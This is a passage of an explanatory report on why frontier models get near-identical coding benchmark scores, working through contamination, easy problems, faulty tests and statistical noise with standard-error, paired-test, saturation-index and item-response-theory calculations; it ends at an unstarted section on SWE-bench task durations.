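# Similar coding benchmark scores across frontier models: contamination, easy problems or comparable ability

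## How close are the scores, and what could explain it?

Coding benchmarks are fixed sets of automatically graded programming problems. AI companies and researchers use them to compare language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. The best-known early benchmarks, from 2021, consist of short Python exercises. Later ones consist of real bugs from software projects. Companies publish a model's scores when they release it, and many readers treat those scores as a ranking.

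In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 80.8% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, the standard coding leaderboard at the time, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 80.6%. The benchmark has 500 problems, so the gap is about one problem. The two models may be about equally good at programming. But unequal models can also get the same score if the problems are too easy, appeared in the models' training data, have bad tests, or are too few.

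### From a problem to a score

Each problem has a written description and a set of tests, which are small programs that run the model's code and compare its output with the right answer. The model usually sees only the description, and the problem counts as solved if its code passes every test. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, argued for this over the older method of measuring how closely a model's text resembles a reference solution. Many different programs can do the same job, and they found that wrong programs often resembled the reference more than right ones did.

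The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems a model solves at the first attempt. Models pick their words partly at random, so the same model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Chen and colleagues therefore drew many samples per problem (n = 200), counted the number c that passed, and estimated the chance that at least one of k samples would pass:

$$\text{pass@}k = \underset{\text{problems}}{\mathbb{E}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

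The fraction is the probability that k samples, picked from the n, include no correct one. For k = 1 it equals (n − c)/n, so pass@1 is c/n averaged over all problems. A larger k can raise the score a lot. Codex, the OpenAI model in that paper, solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

A score also depends on the harness, meaning the prompts, tools and limits the model runs with. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an extreme case in which the same GPT-4 model scored anywhere from 2.7% to 28.3% on an easier subset of SWE-bench, depending on the harness.

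### From short functions to repository repairs

Chen and colleagues' HumanEval benchmark has 164 hand-written problems. Each gives the first line of a Python function and a short description, and the model writes the rest. An average of 7.7 tests then check the result. One problem calls for a function named `incr_list` that adds 1 to every number in a list, so that [1, 2, 3] becomes [2, 3, 4]. The solution takes one line, and Codex got it right in 90% of samples. Another problem supplies code that scrambles text by rotating its letters in groups of three, and the model must write the function that unscrambles it. Codex succeeded in 0.5% of samples.

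Google released MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) a month later. For *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers with basic Python knowledge write 974 tasks that an entry-level programmer should be able to solve. The median solution is five lines long. Unlike HumanEval, MBPP includes each task's three tests in the prompt. The best model at the time solved 59.6% of the tasks, but it had 80 attempts at each, so this figure is not a pass@1 score.

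SWE-bench, from 2023, uses maintenance work instead of exercises. Its problems are bug reports and feature requests that human developers had already resolved, taken from 12 open-source Python repositories, each containing a project's full code. The model receives the text of the report and the code from before the fix, and has to find and edit the right files. Its edit must pass a set of tests that it does not see. Some of these tests failed before the developers' fix, called the reference patch, and passed afterwards; they check that the edit resolves the issue. The others passed both before and after the fix, and check that the edit hasn't broken anything else.

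A typical report concerns SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user found that the function `kernS` crashed on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)" because the code used a variable before giving it a value. The hidden test makes the same call and checks that it returns the right expression. The fix is small, and most of the difficulty lies in finding the faulty lines in a large codebase and repairing them without side effects.

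Many of the original SWE-bench problems were unclear or had unfair tests, so OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 of them, with three reviewers per problem. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems that passed this review. The reviewers estimated that 196 of the 500 would each take a developer less than 15 minutes to fix, and that only 45 would each take more than an hour.

SWE-bench Pro is the harder successor. Its 1,865 tasks take longer to complete and come from public and proprietary code in several programming languages. Most published scores are for a public subset of 731 tasks.

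### The scores, and who reports them

Scores on the two oldest benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, have little room left to rise. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, puts frontier models at or above 95% on both. Its recent values are consensus estimates because no single published number exists. For SWE-bench, the labs' own documents are better sources. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the information sheet for that model, lists competitors' scores beside Google's own, and Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 confirms the 80.8% score (80.84%, averaged over 25 runs). R&D World (2026) compiled the June figures from Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents.

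| Benchmark | Date | Scores (%) | Range (points) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | July 2021 | Codex 28.8; GPT-J 11.4; GPT-3 0 | 28.8 | Chen and colleagues |
| HumanEval | mid-2026 | frontier models at 95 or more | 5 at most | Michels and colleagues |
| MBPP | mid-2026 | frontier models at 95 or more | 5 at most | Michels and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Verified | February 2026 | Opus 4.6 80.8; Gemini 3.1 Pro 80.6; GPT-5.2 80.0; Sonnet 4.6 79.6 | 1.2 | Google DeepMind |
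| SWE-bench Pro | February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex 56.8; GPT-5.2 55.6; Gemini 3.1 Pro 54.2 | 2.6 | Google DeepMind |
| SWE-bench Verified | June 2026 | Mythos 5 95.5; Fable 5 95.0; Mythos Preview 93.9; Opus 4.8 88.6 | 6.9 | R&D World |
| SWE-bench Pro | June 2026 | Mythos 5 80.3; Fable 5 80.0; Mythos Preview 77.8; Opus 4.8 69.2; GPT-5.5 58.6 | 21.7 | R&D World |

(Opus, Sonnet, Fable and Mythos are Anthropic models; the GPT models and Codex come from OpenAI, apart from GPT-J, which is an independent open model.)

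The February scores on SWE-bench Verified are very close, and small changes in how the models are tested are enough to reorder them. Anthropic raised Opus 4.6's score to 81.4% by adding a paragraph to the prompt that told the model to use its tools more and write its own tests first. That gain is more than twice the model's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, lists Opus 4.6 at 79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 76%, a three-point gap, while the labs themselves report almost none. Anthropic also reports a slightly lower score for Opus 4.6 than for its predecessor, Opus 4.5 (80.9%), while Epoch AI puts the newer model two points ahead.

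The same models were much further apart on some other coding tests. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, models carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. Google DeepMind's table, which used the same harness for every model, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 68.5%, Opus 4.6 at 65.4%, Sonnet 4.6 at 59.1% and GPT-5.2 at 54.0%. That is a range of 14.5 points, compared with 1.2 points for the same four models on SWE-bench Verified. The harness accounts for part of the difference, since GPT-5.2 scored 62.2% with OpenAI's own harness, which would close more than half of its gap to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

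By June the scores on both SWE-bench versions had spread out, but the comparison with February is limited. The table's June scores on SWE-bench Verified are all for Anthropic models, since GPT-5.5 has none, so we can't tell from them whether competing labs were still tied. On SWE-bench Pro, where both have scores, Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 by 21.4 points. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reports similar results. However, these are the companies' own figures. Michels and colleagues point out that when Scale, the company behind SWE-bench Pro, runs the public tasks itself, the best results for models of this class are only about 59–61%, and that Scale had not yet tested the June flagships.

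Close scores also occur well below 100%. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports results on APEX-SWE, a separate coding benchmark. Fable 5 scored 65.5%, and the next four models scored between 40.8% and 45.3%, each with a margin of error of about six points. Those four models each left more than half the problems unsolved, yet the benchmark could not clearly rank them.

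Labs have largely stopped reporting scores on the oldest tests. Google DeepMind's February table has no row for HumanEval or MBPP. Anthropic's June report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has a section on SWE-bench Verified and Pro but none on the two older benchmarks, and its September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 also drops SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI has withdrawn its support for both SWE-bench versions, first in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and then in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The newest models may therefore have no published score on the best-known tests.

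### Five explanations for similar scores

The simplest explanation for the similar scores is that the models are about equally good at programming. The February figures give this some support. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were within a point of each other on SWE-bench Verified and within 1.4 points on the harder SWE-bench Pro, where their order reversed. If comparable ability fully explains the scores, the models should also score close together on unpublished problems.

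Two models that differ in ability can get similar scores if the problems are easy, which is called a ceiling effect. When both models solve nearly every problem, only the few that remain can separate them. A model that scores 95% on HumanEval fails about eight of the 164 problems, so even a perfect model could solve only about eight more. A benchmark is saturated when its scores no longer distinguish the top models, and Michels and colleagues consider both HumanEval and MBPP saturated.

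Contamination means that test problems, their solutions or close copies were in a model's training data. The model can then reproduce a solution it has seen instead of working one out. Labs train on much of the same public code, so several models could recall the same answers and get similar scores even if they differ in skill. Chen and colleagues wrote their problems by hand for this reason, after noticing that more than ten public repositories held solutions to problems from one programming contest site. SWE-bench lacks this protection because its problems and fixes come from public repositories. When OpenAI released the Verified version, it warned that contamination was likely. Anthropic tries to remove test material from its training data but concedes that this is "not an exact science".

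Some benchmark problems have tests that reject correct solutions or accept incomplete ones, or descriptions that omit or misstate what the tests require. One MBPP task called for a function "to count the number of squares in a rectangle", without saying what that meant. After Austin and colleagues cleaned up part of the benchmark, their model's success rate on 100 problems that exist in both versions rose from 63% to 79%. Tests that accept wrong code are also common. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added many more tests to HumanEval, and pass@1 fell by up to 19.3% because the original tests had missed errors. Both kinds of fault pull scores together, because every model fails a task that is impossible as written and passes one whose tests catch nothing.

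The last possible explanation is noise, which comes from random sampling, small differences in set-up and the particular problems in the benchmark. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 give a rough idea of its size. They are the same underlying model with different safety restrictions, and their scores differ by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Verified and 0.3 on SWE-bench Pro, though the restrictions may account for some of that. Opus 4.6's February lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro was smaller than either difference.

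Testing the same models on three other kinds of problem can help distinguish these explanations, because each predicts different results. Harder problems keep scores further below the maximum, which leaves room for differences between models to show. Fresh problems are those first published after a model's training data was complete. Altered problems are existing ones reworded or restructured so that the task stays the same but remembered text no longer fits.

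| Cause of the similar scores | Harder problems | Fresh problems of similar difficulty | Altered problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable ability | models stay close | models stay close | scores barely move |
| Easy problems | gaps open | models stay close | models stay close |
| Contamination | gaps may open if the problems are also new to the models | scores fall, more for models that relied on recall | scores fall, more for models that relied on recall |
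| Faulty tasks | gaps open only if the new tests are sound | models stay close if the new tasks have the same faults | little change, unless the rewording supplies a missing requirement |
| Noise | order changes without a pattern | order changes without a pattern | order changes without a pattern |

No single column is enough to explain why the scores are close. Models that still score close together on fresh problems could be equally able, or the fresh problems could be as easy as the old ones. Repairing the tests and regrading the same code is a better check for faulty tasks, and adding problems and repeating the runs is a better check for noise.

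Several causes can also act at once. A model that scores 95% on HumanEval fails about eight problems. Some of those may have faulty tests, which leaves even fewer on which a better model could do better, so chance strongly affects the ranking. Faulty tasks can also increase the effect of contamination. If a task description omits something the tests require, a model that has memorized the reference patch can pass where a model that reasons well but has never seen the patch fails. A weaker model with more exposure to the benchmark could therefore match a stronger one.

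## When is a gap between two scores just noise?

In February, Opus 4.6 led Gemini 3.1 Pro on SWE-bench Verified by one problem out of 500. If the benchmark had used 500 other bug reports of the same kind, or if the labs had run their models again, the order could easily have reversed.

### The standard error of a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's problems as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible problems. What we want to know is the share s of the whole pool that a model would solve, and its score is an estimate of that share. Each problem adds 1 to the model's total with probability s and 0 otherwise, and the variance of one such result is s(1 − s). Variances of independent results add up, so the total over n problems has variance ns(1 − s). The score is the total divided by n, which divides the variance by n². The square root of what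 remains is the standard error:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

About 95% of draws give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true share. When we compare two models, both scores are uncertain, so the standard error of their difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or about 1.4 times the standard error of one score if the two errors are close. By the usual 5% convention, chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap only if the gap exceeds 1.96 times the standard error of the difference.

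| Benchmark | Problems | Both models near | Standard error of one score (points) | Gap needed (points) | Gap needed (problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 95% | 1.7 | 4.7 | 8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 80% | 1.8 | 5.0 | 25 |
| SWE-bench Pro (public) | 731 | 55% | 1.8 | 5.1 | 38 |

A model that scores 95% on HumanEval fails about eight problems in total. In February, the full range of scores in Google DeepMind's table was 1.2 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.6 on SWE-bench Pro, so neither benchmark separated the models by this standard. But Fable 5's 21.4-point lead over GPT-5.5 in June was about nine standard errors. Luck in the choice of problems can't explain a gap that large, though differences in set-up might explain part of it.

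The formula understates the uncertainty for small benchmarks and for scores near 100%. A model that solved all 164 HumanEval problems would get a standard error of zero, as if it were certain to solve every similar problem. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated benchmarks whose true values they knew. With 100 problems, the simple "95%" intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula that is more accurate for scores near 0% or 100%. For a model that solves 156 of 164 problems, the simple interval runs from 91.8% to 98.4% and the Wilson interval from 90.7% to 97.5%. For a perfect score, the Wilson interval runs from 97.7% to 100%.

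A bigger worry for SWE-bench is that its problems are related to each other. The formula assumes that each problem is an independent draw, but the benchmark's problems come from only 12 repositories, and a model that knows one repository well will tend to do well on all the problems from it. Miller shows how to correct for such clusters. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correction tripled the standard error. The 1.8-point figure for SWE-bench Verified therefore probably understates how uncertain we should be about a model's skill on Python projects in general.

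### Comparing the models problem by problem

The table's last two columns treat the two models as if they had sat different exams. In fact they face the same problems, and a problem that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. An unlucky draw of hard problems lowers both scores and leaves the difference mostly unchanged. In Miller's notation, where x is a model's average score on a given problem, the saving is

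$$\text{Var}_{\text{paired}} = \text{Var}_{\text{unpaired}} - \frac{2\,\text{Cov}(x_A, x_B)}{n}$$

For right-or-wrong results, the standard paired method is McNemar's test, from 1947. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to check whether compressing a language model has damaged it. The test uses only the problems that one model solved and the other didn't. Let b be the number that only model A solved and c the number that only model B solved. If the models are equally good, each of these problems is like a coin toss, and (b − c)²/(b + c) exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

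Here are two invented cases with 500 problems and one attempt at each. The total scores are identical in both.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both models solve | 380 | 340 |
| Only A solves (b) | 24 | 64 |
| Only B solves (c) | 10 | 50 |
| Neither solves | 86 | 46 |
| Score of A | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| Score of B | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| (b − c)²/(b + c) | 5.8 | 1.7 |

A leads by 2.8 points with a standard error of 2.6, so the totals alone don't show that A is better in either case. The paired test distinguishes the two cases. In case 1, the models disagree on only 34 problems, and A wins 24 to 10. A fair coin tossed 34 times would split at least that unevenly only 2.4% of the time. In case 2, they disagree on 114 problems, and A wins 64 to 50, a split at least as uneven as a fair coin would give about one time in five. The test requires each model's result on every problem, so a reader who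 has only the two totals can't tell which case applies.

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks and found that, as a rule of thumb, the paired standard error of the difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. Pairing therefore cuts the gap needed on SWE-bench Verified from 5.0 points to about 3.5. The reduction is larger for near-identical models. Kübler and colleagues note that a compressed model and its original typically disagree on about 10% of items, in which case ignoring the pairing overstates the standard error by a factor of about 2.2.

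The coin-toss logic also sets a minimum lead. If two models disagree on five problems and A wins all five, the probability of a result that one-sided is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.3%. With six problems, it is 3.1%. So with one attempt per problem, a lead of fewer than six problems can never pass the 5% test. Six problems are 3.7 points on HumanEval and 1.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, which was Opus 4.6's lead over Sonnet 4.6 in February. If each score had come from a single run, that lead would have passed the test only if Opus 4.6 had solved every problem that Sonnet 4.6 solved, plus six more.

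Leaderboards compare many models at once, which makes false alarms more likely. Four models form six pairs, and six independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm about a quarter of the time. The usual remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of pairs, which gives a threshold of 0.8% that case 1 above would no longer meet. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, tested six open models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that claims that one model beats another need both question-by-question pairing and a correction of this kind.

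### Different problems and repeated runs

Two kinds of chance contribute to the standard error. One is the choice of problems and the other is the model's own randomness, which changes its answers from run to run. If V_problems is the variance between problems in the model's solve rate, V_runs is the average variance between its attempts at the same problem, and the model makes K attempts at each problem, then

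$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{V_{\text{problems}} + V_{\text{runs}}/K}{n}$$

For K = 1 this equals s(1 − s)/n, so the simple formula already covers both kinds. Consider a model that always solves the same 400 of 500 problems and always fails the other 100. Its score never changes between runs, yet its standard error is still 1.8 points because it could have scored higher or lower on a different set of problems. A model with an 80% chance of solving each problem has the same standard error, but all of it comes from variation between runs, so averaging over enough runs would remove it. Real models fall between these two cases. In Miller's worked example, which spreads problem difficulty evenly, two attempts per problem cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

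Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores on SWE-bench Verified vary from run to run. They tested three open models with two harnesses at two temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words). They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. Within a combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The median standard deviation was about 1.5 points, so detecting a true 2-point improvement takes about nine runs per model, and a 1-point improvement takes 36.

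Runs of the same model still differed at temperature zero, a setting that should in theory make a model deterministic. Small rounding differences in the hardware and software still change a word here and there. On one task from the web framework Django, two runs matched for 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then phrased a single sentence differently. One run then searched a specific file, put its edit in the wrong place and failed, while the other searched a whole directory and succeeded. Zero temperature also lowered one model's average from 31.4% to 20.4%, which supports Miller's advice not to use the setting to reduce noise.

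These models solved between roughly 16% and 64% of the problems, so the results may not carry over exactly to models at 80% or 95%. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up whole programs, ran eight recent agents on every task three times. Each agent's scores had a standard deviation of between 0.6 and 3.9 points. The same agents came first, second and last in all three rounds, and only close neighbours in the ranking swapped places. Run-to-run noise can therefore reorder agents with nearly equal scores, but it has little effect on large gaps.

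Pairing and repetition work best together. Wang calculates that telling apart two models near 50% on HumanEval requires a gap of 11 points with neither method, 8 points with either one alone, and 2 to 4 points with both. Using both helps so much because, for most pairs of models, the noise left after pairing comes more from the runs than from the problems.

Anthropic averaged Opus 4.6's score over 25 runs. If its runs vary about as much as those of the models Bjarnason and colleagues studied, the average is accurate to about 0.3 points for these 500 problems. That is enough for someone who cares only about these problems, as in Wang's example of a driving test with published questions, where knowing those questions is the whole aim. But people read coding scores as evidence about other code, so the choice of problems adds uncertainty that repeated runs don't reduce.

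More problems do reduce it, but the numbers get large quickly. Miller gives a formula for the number of problems needed to detect a true gap δ with 80% probability:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, V}{\delta^2}$$

V, the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on one problem, is about 0.16 by Wang's rule of thumb when both models score near 80% with one attempt per problem. Detecting a true gap of 5 points then takes about 500 problems, the size of SWE-bench Verified. Detecting a 1-point gap takes about 12,500 problems, and a 0.2-point gap more than 300,000.

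### How many benchmarks have stopped separating the top models?

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines whether gaps between top models are just noise on 60 text benchmarks, including HumanEval, SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated set of programming problems. It calls a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score possible in practice. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to that limit, it calls the benchmark stagnated.

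Their saturation index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}_\Delta}, \qquad S = \exp(-R^2)$$

SE_Δ is their estimate of the standard error of the difference. The index is 1 when the top five scores are identical, 0.37 when the first and fifth are one standard error apart, and 0.02 when they are two apart. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high at 0.7 or above and very high at 0.9 or above. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation.

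The index takes the best observed score as the ceiling, so it doesn't measure the second condition separately. LiveBench, a regularly updated mix of tasks, gets 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%, and the paper describes that case as stagnation. The 29 benchmarks therefore have top five scores that are close together, but models have not necessarily mastered them. The index also leaves out the scores between first and fifth place, so it can miss a tie at the very top.

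Age and size had the most consistent links with saturation when the researchers analysed all the benchmarks' properties together. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant by itself. They attribute it to developers optimising for a fixed target until the leading models converge, but acknowledge that their data can't establish the cause. Larger benchmarks had lower saturation, partly because of how the index is calculated. The same five scores on a bigger test give a smaller standard error and therefore a lower value.

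Most surprisingly, Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, even though private test sets limit contamination and would be expected to last longer. They advise designers not to rely on secrecy alone. However, they compared 56 public benchmarks with only four private ones. If two of the four were saturated, the Wilson interval for the underlying rate would run from 15% to 85%, so private tests could be much better or much worse than public ones. The index also measures only the gaps between the top scores. If training on the test problems raised every leading model's score by the same amount, keeping the problems secret would prevent that inflation without changing the gaps.

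The standard error inside the index is a more serious problem. The formula uses the square root of the number of problems, n, instead of n itself, so a benchmark with 500 problems counts as if it had about 22. The researchers chose this because their benchmarks range from a few dozen to hundreds of thousands of items, and they didn't want size to dominate the results. Recalculating three of their examples with the ordinary n shows that the choice makes a large difference.

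| Benchmark | Problems | Gap between first and fifth (points) | Index with √n | Index with n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

With the ordinary formula, LiveCodeBench goes from highly saturated to not saturated at all, because its first and fifth models are 2.9 standard errors apart. The categories also conflict with the paper's significance test, under which models count as indistinguishable when R is below 1.96. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, has an R of 1.23 with the square root, yet the paper describes it as having strong discriminative power.

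Akhtar and colleagues checked how sensitive the index is to this choice. Only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category when they used n itself, and 23.3% did when they ignored size. The benchmarks' order from most to least saturated changed much less (rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.88). The order is therefore fairly trustworthy, but the count of 29 is not. That count would shrink with the ordinary n because every index value would fall.

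The February scores on SWE-bench Verified are tied whether the index uses the square root of n or n itself. For the four models in Google DeepMind's table, using the fourth score in place of the fifth, the index is 0.99 with the square root and 0.80 with n. For the five June scores on SWE-bench Pro, it is 0.04 with the square root and practically zero with n.

*Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts two models as different if their gap exceeds 2% of the range of scores on the benchmark, regardless of how many problems the benchmark has. HumanEval ranks 113th of 158 overall, but it gets a perfect 1.0 on the part of the index that measures separation between pairs of models. The overall ranking also includes remaining headroom and how many capable models report a score. Only four models in the sample reported a HumanEval score, and the threshold for them is about 0.3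 points, or half a problem. A lead of one problem therefore counts as a real difference, whereas the paired test requires a lead of at least six.

### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "equal"

A test that finds no significant difference may be too weak to detect one. In Miller's example, one fictional model trails another by 3.1 points on HumanEval, and the paired 95% interval for the difference runs from −7.2 to +1.0 points. The interval includes zero, so the gap is not significant, but it also includes a deficit of seven points, which most users would care about.

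To support a claim that two models are equal, an evaluator first chooses an equivalence margin, the largest gap that would be too small to matter. The evaluator then calculates a confidence interval for the difference in scores and calls the models equivalent only if the whole interval lies inside the margin (by convention a 90% interval, which corresponds to two one-sided tests at 5%). The starting assumption is that the models differ by at least the margin, so if there are too few problems, the interval is wide and the test fails to show equivalence.

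For Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on SWE-bench Verified, Wang's rule of thumb gives a paired standard error of about 1.8 points for single runs. The 90% interval around the 0.2-point lead then runs from about −2.7 to +3.1, so the two models would count as equivalent with a margin of 5 points but not 2. If the models were equal, a benchmark would need about 3,400 problems to have an 80% chance of showing that they are equivalent within 2 points, though fewer would be needed with repeated runs.

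The evaluator has to fix the margin before seeing the results, since almost any pair of models could pass with a wide enough one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which concerns changes in models' behaviour and not coding, sets its bounds in advance. It also checks for false alarms by applying the whole procedure to two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. The paper cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If that holds for coding benchmarks, the intervals above are too narrow, and both a real lead and real equality are harder to establish than these calculations suggest.

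## Can easy problems alone make unequal models tie?

Item response theory, which exam designers use for tests such as the SAT, lets us calculate how much of a model's advantage disappears when most of the problems are easy (the ceiling effect).

### Ability minus difficulty

The simplest version of the theory, the Rasch model, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each problem a difficulty b, both on the same scale. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, applied it to coding agents, which are language models that work through a task with tools. The probability that an agent solves a problem is

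$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

An agent whose ability equals the problem's difficulty succeeds half the time. The formula is easier to use when rearranged:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta - b$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of success. If one model's ability is one unit higher than another's, its log-odds are one unit higher on every problem, so its odds of success are 2.7 times as high. The gap in percentage points depends on the weaker model's success rate.

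| Weaker model solves | Model one unit better solves | Gap (points) | Problems needed to detect the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73.1% | 23.1 | 66 |
| 80% | 91.6% | 11.6 | 140 |
| 95% | 98.1% | 3.1 | 540 |
| 99% | 99.6% | 0.6 | 2,700 |

(The last column uses Miller's formula for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. It assumes one attempt per problem and problems of equal difficulty.)

If the weaker model solved half of HumanEval's 164 problems, a model one unit stronger would solve about 38 more. If the weaker model solved 95%, the stronger one would solve only about five more, which is less than the lead of eight needed to make chance an unlikely explanation in the previous section's calculation. So two models that differ by a full unit can easily tie on HumanEval, even without contamination or faulty tests.

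When a model's ability rises slightly, its chance P of solving a problem rises in proportion to P(1 − P). This quantity is also the problem's Fisher information, which measures how much one result on the problem narrows down the model's ability. It is 0.25 for a problem that the model solves half the time, 0.0475 at 95% and 0.0099 at 99%. One problem at 50% therefore gives about as much information about ability as five at 95% or 25 at 99%. Ge and colleagues used this to test new agents on fewer tasks. After each result, they update their estimate of the agent's ability and pick the remaining task with the highest information.

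### When a few problems do all the work

Real benchmarks mix easy and hard problems. Here is an invented test of 100 problems for two models, one with ability 0 and the other with ability 1.

| Problems | Difficulty | Weaker model solves | Stronger model solves | Share of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 very easy | −6 | 87.8 | 87.9 | 10% |
| 8 well matched | 0 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 90% |
| 4 far too hard | +6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | under 1% |
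| All 100 | | 91.8 | 93.8 | |

The expected gap is two points, and almost all of it comes from eight problems. On those eight alone, the models would score 50% and 73%. The very hard problems, like the very easy ones, do little to separate the models, because neither model solves them. The whole test gives about as much information on the weaker model's ability as nine well-matched problems would. A thousand more very easy problems would add only about as much as ten well-matched ones.

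Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) make the same point formally in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*. If Δ(z) is the difference between two models' solve rates at difficulty z, the gap between their scores on a benchmark is the average of Δ(z) over its problems. Two benchmarks with different mixes of difficulty can therefore give different gaps, or even opposite rankings, for the same two models.

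One study estimated problem difficulties for 25 benchmarks with the Rasch model. For HumanEval and most of the others, it used results from 12 models of very different sizes. HumanEval's problems are spread unevenly across the difficulty range. The widest gap between problems covers 16.5% of the range, and the five widest gaps together cover 42%. If a model's ability improved only within one of these gaps, its score might not change at all, however often evaluators repeated the test.

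Sun and colleagues measured each benchmark on a scale from its own easiest problem to its own hardest. A benchmark's problems could be spread evenly across that scale and still be too easy for every frontier model, so we also have to look at what the problems require.

### What HumanEval and MBPP ask for

*The Fault in our Stars* (Siddiq, Dristi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed nine code benchmarks and found that MBPP's tasks need only Python's built-in features, while HumanEval's need at most the standard library. The average HumanEval reference solution is 54 tokens long, and the longest is 240.

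Dai, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *MHPP*, examined HumanEval and MBPP by hand. They sorted HumanEval's problems by what makes them challenging, such as a long description with irrelevant details, unstated boundary cases or many steps. They classed 17.7% as basic, meaning elementary arithmetic or text handling, and another 20.1% as mainly testing knowledge of Python. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek Coder made far fewer mistakes on these two groups than on the rest. MBPP's descriptions average about 16 words, and 77% of its problems concern mathematics or lists. The sorting relies on judgement and on the errors of models that are now old. Frontier models score 95% or more on HumanEval, so most of the problems that Dai and colleagues considered challenging must be easy for them too.

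Dai and colleagues then wrote 210 harder problems, with descriptions averaging 168 words and solutions averaging 15 lines. GPT-4o solved 51.1% of these, compared with 91.0% of HumanEval. DeepSeek-V2.5 had scored close to GPT-4o on HumanEval but solved only 42.0% of the new problems. Dai and colleagues attribute the wider gap both to the difficulty of their problems and to no model having seen them. Difficulty alone could account for much of it. The 9.1-point gap on the new problems is 0.37 log-odds units. Even without contamination, a model 0.37 units behind GPT-4o on HumanEval would score 87.5%, only 3.5 points lower.

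Weak tests make easy problems even easier. One HumanEval problem asks for the elements that two lists have in common, in sorted order. ChatGPT's code sorted the common elements but then converted them to a Python set, which doesn't preserve order, and still passed every test. In the Rasch model, weak tests lower a problem's difficulty because a flawed solution can pass.

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* expanded HumanEval to about 80 times as many tests. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2% and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%, narrowing the gap between them from 15.2 points to 12.8. Stricter grading therefore left both models further below the maximum score but did not separate them any better. It did reverse some close rankings. For example, Phind-CodeLlama, an open model, went from 1.9 points behind ChatGPT to 3.7 points ahead. Those gaps amount to only three and six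 problems, so chance could explain either one.

### How long would the SWE-bench Verified tasks take a person?

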